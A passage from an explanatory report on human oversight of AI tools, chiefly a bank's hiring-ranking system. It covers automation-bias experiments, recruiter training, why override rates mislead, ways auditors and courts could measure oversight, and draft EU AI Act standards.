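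The strongest evidence for design comes from a trial that gave some trained doctors extra help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly divided 72 doctors with AI training into two groups. Both groups could consult ChatGPT on six cases, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three of its recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a rating generated by three other language models.

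Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Everyone in the trial had training, so it shows that a better screen can help trained people do better still. It does not show that the screen would help untrained people, who might not know what to do when the light turns red. The method also makes the overseer depend on other AI models. If all of them make the same mistake, such as undervaluing foreign degrees, the light stays green and the overseer gets no warning.

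Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. A ranking tool could therefore hide its score until the recruiter has recorded an opinion. This would not guarantee good judgement, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment stated their preferences first and still followed the fair and the biased AI about equally often.

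On the present evidence, those who emphasise design and working conditions have the better case. Short general courses have had weak or mixed effects, and overseers cannot judge a file they have no time to open. But design cannot replace expertise, because somebody still has to decide whether a flagged score is wrong.

### A course for the bank's recruiter

The experiments support a course that is mostly practice and mostly about this particular tool. It could have four parts:

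1. The tool's known faults, expressed as errors. "It misjudges one foreign degree in four" is more useful than "it is 95% accurate overall".
2. Training in the judgements the tool gets wrong, such as how to compare foreign qualifications or assess a career break.
3. Practice on old applications, some with right scores and some with wrong ones. The recruiter writes down a view, sees the score, makes a decision and then learns whether it was correct.
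4. Practice in overriding a score and stopping a faulty run, using the real screen.

The practice files need to include plenty of right scores, or the recruiter will learn to reject everything. Suppose that before the course, the recruiter accepts 18 of 20 right scores and 12 of 20 wrong ones. If the recruiter afterwards accepts 17 right scores and five wrong ones, *d′* has risen from about 1.0 to 1.7 and the course has worked. If the recruiter instead accepts 12 right scores and six wrong ones, the number of missed errors has halved because the recruiter is more suspicious, but *d′* has fallen to about 0.8, which means the recruiter is worse at telling right scores from wrong ones.

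The bank should also tell the recruiter that wrong scores are much rarer in real work than in the exercise. It should repeat the exercise, because the evidence for workshops covers only a few days. It should also update the files whenever the seller changes the tool.

No experiment has tested this whole course on recruiters. The part about feedback has the least direct support, although people seem unlikely to learn to recognise errors without finding out which ones they missed. The recruiter's manager should also take part, because the manager decides how many files the recruiter gets each day and what happens after an override.

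## How can a regulator or court tell whether oversight works?

The best evidence comes from comparing the errors that remain after a person reviews an AI system's output with the errors the system would have made alone. Training certificates, stop buttons and counts of overridden results are easier to document, but none measures this difference.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests. At one extreme, an auditor turns Article 14 of the EU AI Act into a checklist. At the other, researchers watch real overseers use the system and count the errors the overseers catch.

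The paper's sample checklist includes whether someone has told the overseer that people tend to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Other checklists are much longer, such as Punzi and colleagues' checklist for recruitment software, which has 94 items and 488 guiding questions. One question is about the information that helps recruiters interpret a score, and a seller can answer it by documenting the explanations its tool produces. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that an operator can take control of the system at any time.

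A checklist is better at showing that oversight is inadequate than at showing that it works. If the bank's ranking tool has no way to stop a faulty run, the problem is clear without an experiment. But even when the tool has a stop button, the auditor doesn't know whether the recruiter would notice the fault in time to press it. The recruiter's rejections don't settle the question either, because a rejection looks the same whether or not the recruiter read the file. Bauer argues that regulators can observe only procedure, such as whether a company assigned and trained someone, and that procedure is a poor proxy for the ability to oversee.

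In an experiment, overseers might monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. Researchers could also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining a score. Such experiments can prove that oversight works under the conditions of the test. But they require people who know how to run them, and a reliable conclusion often takes several studies. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often to repeat the tests, for example whether to do so after every software update or change of staff.

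Test results from one setting may not apply in another, because overseers' tasks and skills differ. Someone overseeing a self-driving car must stay alert for long periods, while a recruiter may need training in moral reasoning. Even two employers using the same tool can get different results. Suppose the seller of a hiring tool tests human oversight of it at a hospital, where recruiters have ten minutes per file and know foreign nursing qualifications well. A good result there is weak evidence that oversight will work at a bank whose recruiter has 18 seconds per file and cannot judge a foreign accounting degree.

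Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, such as by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. This would save money but could miss some of the worst cases. A bank whose paperwork is perfect but whose recruiter is exhausted would clearly pass the checklist, so no experiment would be run. A regulator would do better to test the systems where a missed error could do the most harm, plus a few chosen at random.

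They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always justify it afterwards as the best possible. A company could guard against this by recording, before testing its overseers, what share of errors they must catch.

### Two recruiters with the same override rate

The override rate is the share of outputs that a person changes. It is easy to calculate but can be a very misleading measure of that person's independence.

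Suppose a tool recommends whether to interview each of 1,000 applicants, and 100 of its recommendations are wrong. Two recruiters each override 100 recommendations. One reads the files, while the other chooses which to override at random and has average luck. Because each recommendation is either yes or no, overriding a wrong one corrects it and overriding a right one creates an error.

| | No human review | Recruiter who reads | Recruiter who overrides at random |
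|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong ones corrected | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Right ones overturned | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong ones missed | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 100 | 80 | 180 |

Both recruiters have an override rate of 10%, but the first removes a fifth of the errors and the second nearly doubles them. A regulator that required a rate of at least 10% would approve both. The requirement might also lead a recruiter who had agreed with everything to start overriding at random, which would add 80 errors.

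A regulator should ask for these figures instead:

- The share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches, *c*. This is 60% for the first recruiter and 10% for the second.
- The share of right outputs that the overseer overturns, *f*. This is 40 out of 900, or about 4.4%, for the first recruiter and 10% for the second.
- The number of errors with and without the human.

If the tool produces *W* wrong outputs and *R* right ones, the number of errors after human review is

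*E* = *W*(1 − *c*) + *Rf*

Without review, errors total *W*. The review therefore reduces errors only if *cW* is greater than *fR*, that is, if *c*/*f* is greater than *R*/*W*. Here *R*/*W* is 9 and the first recruiter's *c*/*f* is 13.5, so the review helps. The second recruiter's *c*/*f* is 1, because someone who overrides at random is equally likely to overturn right and wrong outputs.

For the same reason, a test result can become outdated even if the recruiter's skill stays the same. Suppose the seller improves the tool until only 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and *R*/*W* rises to 49. If the first recruiter still catches 60% of the wrong recommendations and overturns 4.4% of the right ones, the review corrects 12 errors and creates about 44. The final decisions contain about 52 errors, compared with 20 from the tool alone. A real recruiter might adapt and override less often,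 but the bank would have to measure again to find out.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. People can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or achieve "synergy", in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. To test for synergy, a regulator also needs to know how many errors recruiters make without the tool.

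A review that reduces total errors can still be unfair. If the 40 people whose good recommendations the first recruiter overturned were all women, the review would have made the process more accurate but also more discriminatory. The bank should report the figures for each group, and count wrongful rejections separately from unsuitable invitations.

### Finding the errors to count

To calculate any of these shares, someone has to know which outputs were wrong. A hospital can often check a scan against a later operation. A bank sees how the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have, so it can identify bad hires from its own records much more readily than wrongful rejections. Some questions also have no agreed answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, and a system cannot satisfy them all at once.

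One partial solution is a blind second review. An experienced recruiter rereads a random sample of files, including rejections, without seeing the tool's score or the first recruiter's decision. If the two recruiters disagree about a file, the bank knows to examine it further, though the disagreement does not prove that the first recruiter was wrong.

The bank could also plant test cases whose right answers nobody can dispute, such as old applications with altered scores. For example, it might mark an accountant as unqualified even though they hold the required foreign degree.

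A test with only a few such cases gives an imprecise result. If recruiters catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The bank also needs to include correct scores in the test to find out how often its recruiters overturn them. At ten minutes per file, a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct scores takes more than 33 hours, but several recruiters can share the work if the regulator wants to assess the bank rather than one individual.

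### What each kind of evidence can hide

An inspector at the bank would probably start with its records and working conditions.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Which files the recruiter opened and which results changed | The reasons for a decision, and anything the system does not record |
| Time per case | That nobody could have read the files | An open file that nobody is reading, or an average that combines 20 careful reviews with 180 instant ones |
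| Planted test cases | How many known errors recruiters catch | Faults that nobody thought to plant, and extra alertness during a test |
| Staffing | Whether there are enough working hours for the number of files | A reviewer who has other duties or lacks the necessary expertise |
| Rules and pay | Whether the bank officially penalises overrides | A manager's informal disapproval |

Staffing is the easiest thing to check, and checking it requires no surveillance. An inspector can see from the work schedule alone that one hour is not enough for 200 files.

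Proving that overriding carries no penalty is harder, because a manager can question every override even when a written policy allows them. An inspector could compare the appraisals of recruiters who override often with those of colleagues who rarely do, check whether bonuses reward speed, and interview staff in confidence. The inspector could also check whether the software makes rejecting a score harder than accepting it, for example by requiring a page of explanation to reject but only one click to accept.

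Logs are more useful if the bank analyses them while the tool is in use. Punzi and colleagues suggest automatic alerts when a fairness measure crosses a safety threshold. An alert could show that the tool has started rejecting most applicants from one language group, but not whether the recruiter noticed.

A court usually has the further problem of deciding about a single applicant. Suppose that, in tests, recruiters catch 60% of wrongful rejections when they have ten minutes per file and 10% when they have 18 seconds. An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected could argue that a ten-minute review would probably have corrected the result. That might persuade a court that asks what is more likely than not, but it would not satisfy one that requires near certainty.

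### What monitoring costs the recruiter

Several of these methods involve watching the recruiter closely. A log of every click and pause is personal data about an employee, so the GDPR protects the recruiter as well as the applicants. Planted cases also deceive the recruiter about which applications are real. The bank can reduce the deception by telling staff that it runs such tests, without saying when.

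Monitoring can also change the decisions it is meant to measure. If the bank disciplines recruiters for every planted error they miss, they may overturn any recommendation that looks doubtful, including good ones. If managers watch the average time per case, recruiters may keep files open longer without reading them.

A regulator could ask for results by team rather than by name, limit how long the bank keeps detailed logs, and discourage it from using test results to discipline staff. But team averages can hide one person who approves everything. An independent auditor could hold the individual results and tell the bank only when someone needs help or a lighter workload.

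Automating the monitoring would not avoid the problem, because the AI Act also lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. Software that evaluated the recruiter's overrides might therefore need its own human overseer.

### A European standard in draft

Technical standards could settle some of these questions. According to the European Parliament, the Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it conforms to harmonised standards that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal. Sellers would have a strong reason to test oversight seriously if a standard required it, but if the standard required only an on-screen warning, they could gain the same legal advantage much more cheaply.

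Germany's standards body, DIN, published the European draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Its table of contents lists clauses on testing for automation bias, how quickly overseers must react, overload, and reviewing decisions afterwards. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. For biometric identification, it covers the independence of the reviewers, which determines how effective the Act's two-person check is.

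The clause on testing is promising because it goes beyond the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 mentions. But the part on automation bias takes up less than a page, which leaves little room to specify how many people to test, which errors to test them with, or what result is good enough.

The draft is also aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, a page from the British standards body BSI. A seller could therefore meet the standard by testing its system with rested recruiters, while the bank gives its own recruiter 18 seconds per file. The seller's compliance would not show whether the bank has provided the necessary support.

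The first version of the oversight standard may arrive quickly because the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted an exceptional fast procedure for AI standards. If the public consultation on a draft has a positive outcome, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, a weak test might become official despite objections raised during the consultation.

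Related standards are also unfinished. In May 2026, CEN members received a draft standard on logging, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment. It could affect what evidence an inspector finds later. International guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was open for comment until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the guidance as under development in July. Following ISO/IEC 42105 would not create a presumption of compliance unless the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

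These choices have legal effects, although private organisations write the standards. A non-governmental organisation complained in July 2025 that the European Commission had not done enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but asked the Commission for more openness.

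### Should tests be compulsory?

Before the EU adopted the AI Act, Walter proposed in *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023) testing human oversight empirically for every high-risk use. Walter also wanted the Act's Article 14 to acknowledge that people often struggle to judge an algorithm's advice, and wanted overseers to receive feedback on their past decisions.

An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for randomised controlled trials as part of the conformity assessment for high-risk systems. It says nobody should use a system in its tested form if the trial shows biases that oversight cannot prevent. The article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A seller therefore cannot assume that its customers' overseers will improve with practice.

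Article 14 as adopted does not require such a trial. The strongest reason to add one is that the seller would have to find out whether oversight works before anyone depends on it, much as Green would require public agencies to do. The trial would also give regulators a result to compare with what happens later.

The obvious objection to such a trial is its cost. If 40 recruiters each read 200 files for ten minutes, the work takes about 1,330 hours and costs about €53,000 at €40 an hour, before the seller pays the researchers. That could be a heavy burden for a small company, especially if it had to repeat the trial after every update. The trial would also miss faults in the way a particular customer organises the work.

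A more affordable rule would require a full trial only where errors could do serious harm, and repeat it only after changes likely to affect oversight. The seller would publish the result along with the workload, the overseers' qualifications and the catch rate. A customer that gave its overseers much less time could not rely on the seller's figures and would have to run its own test with planted cases.
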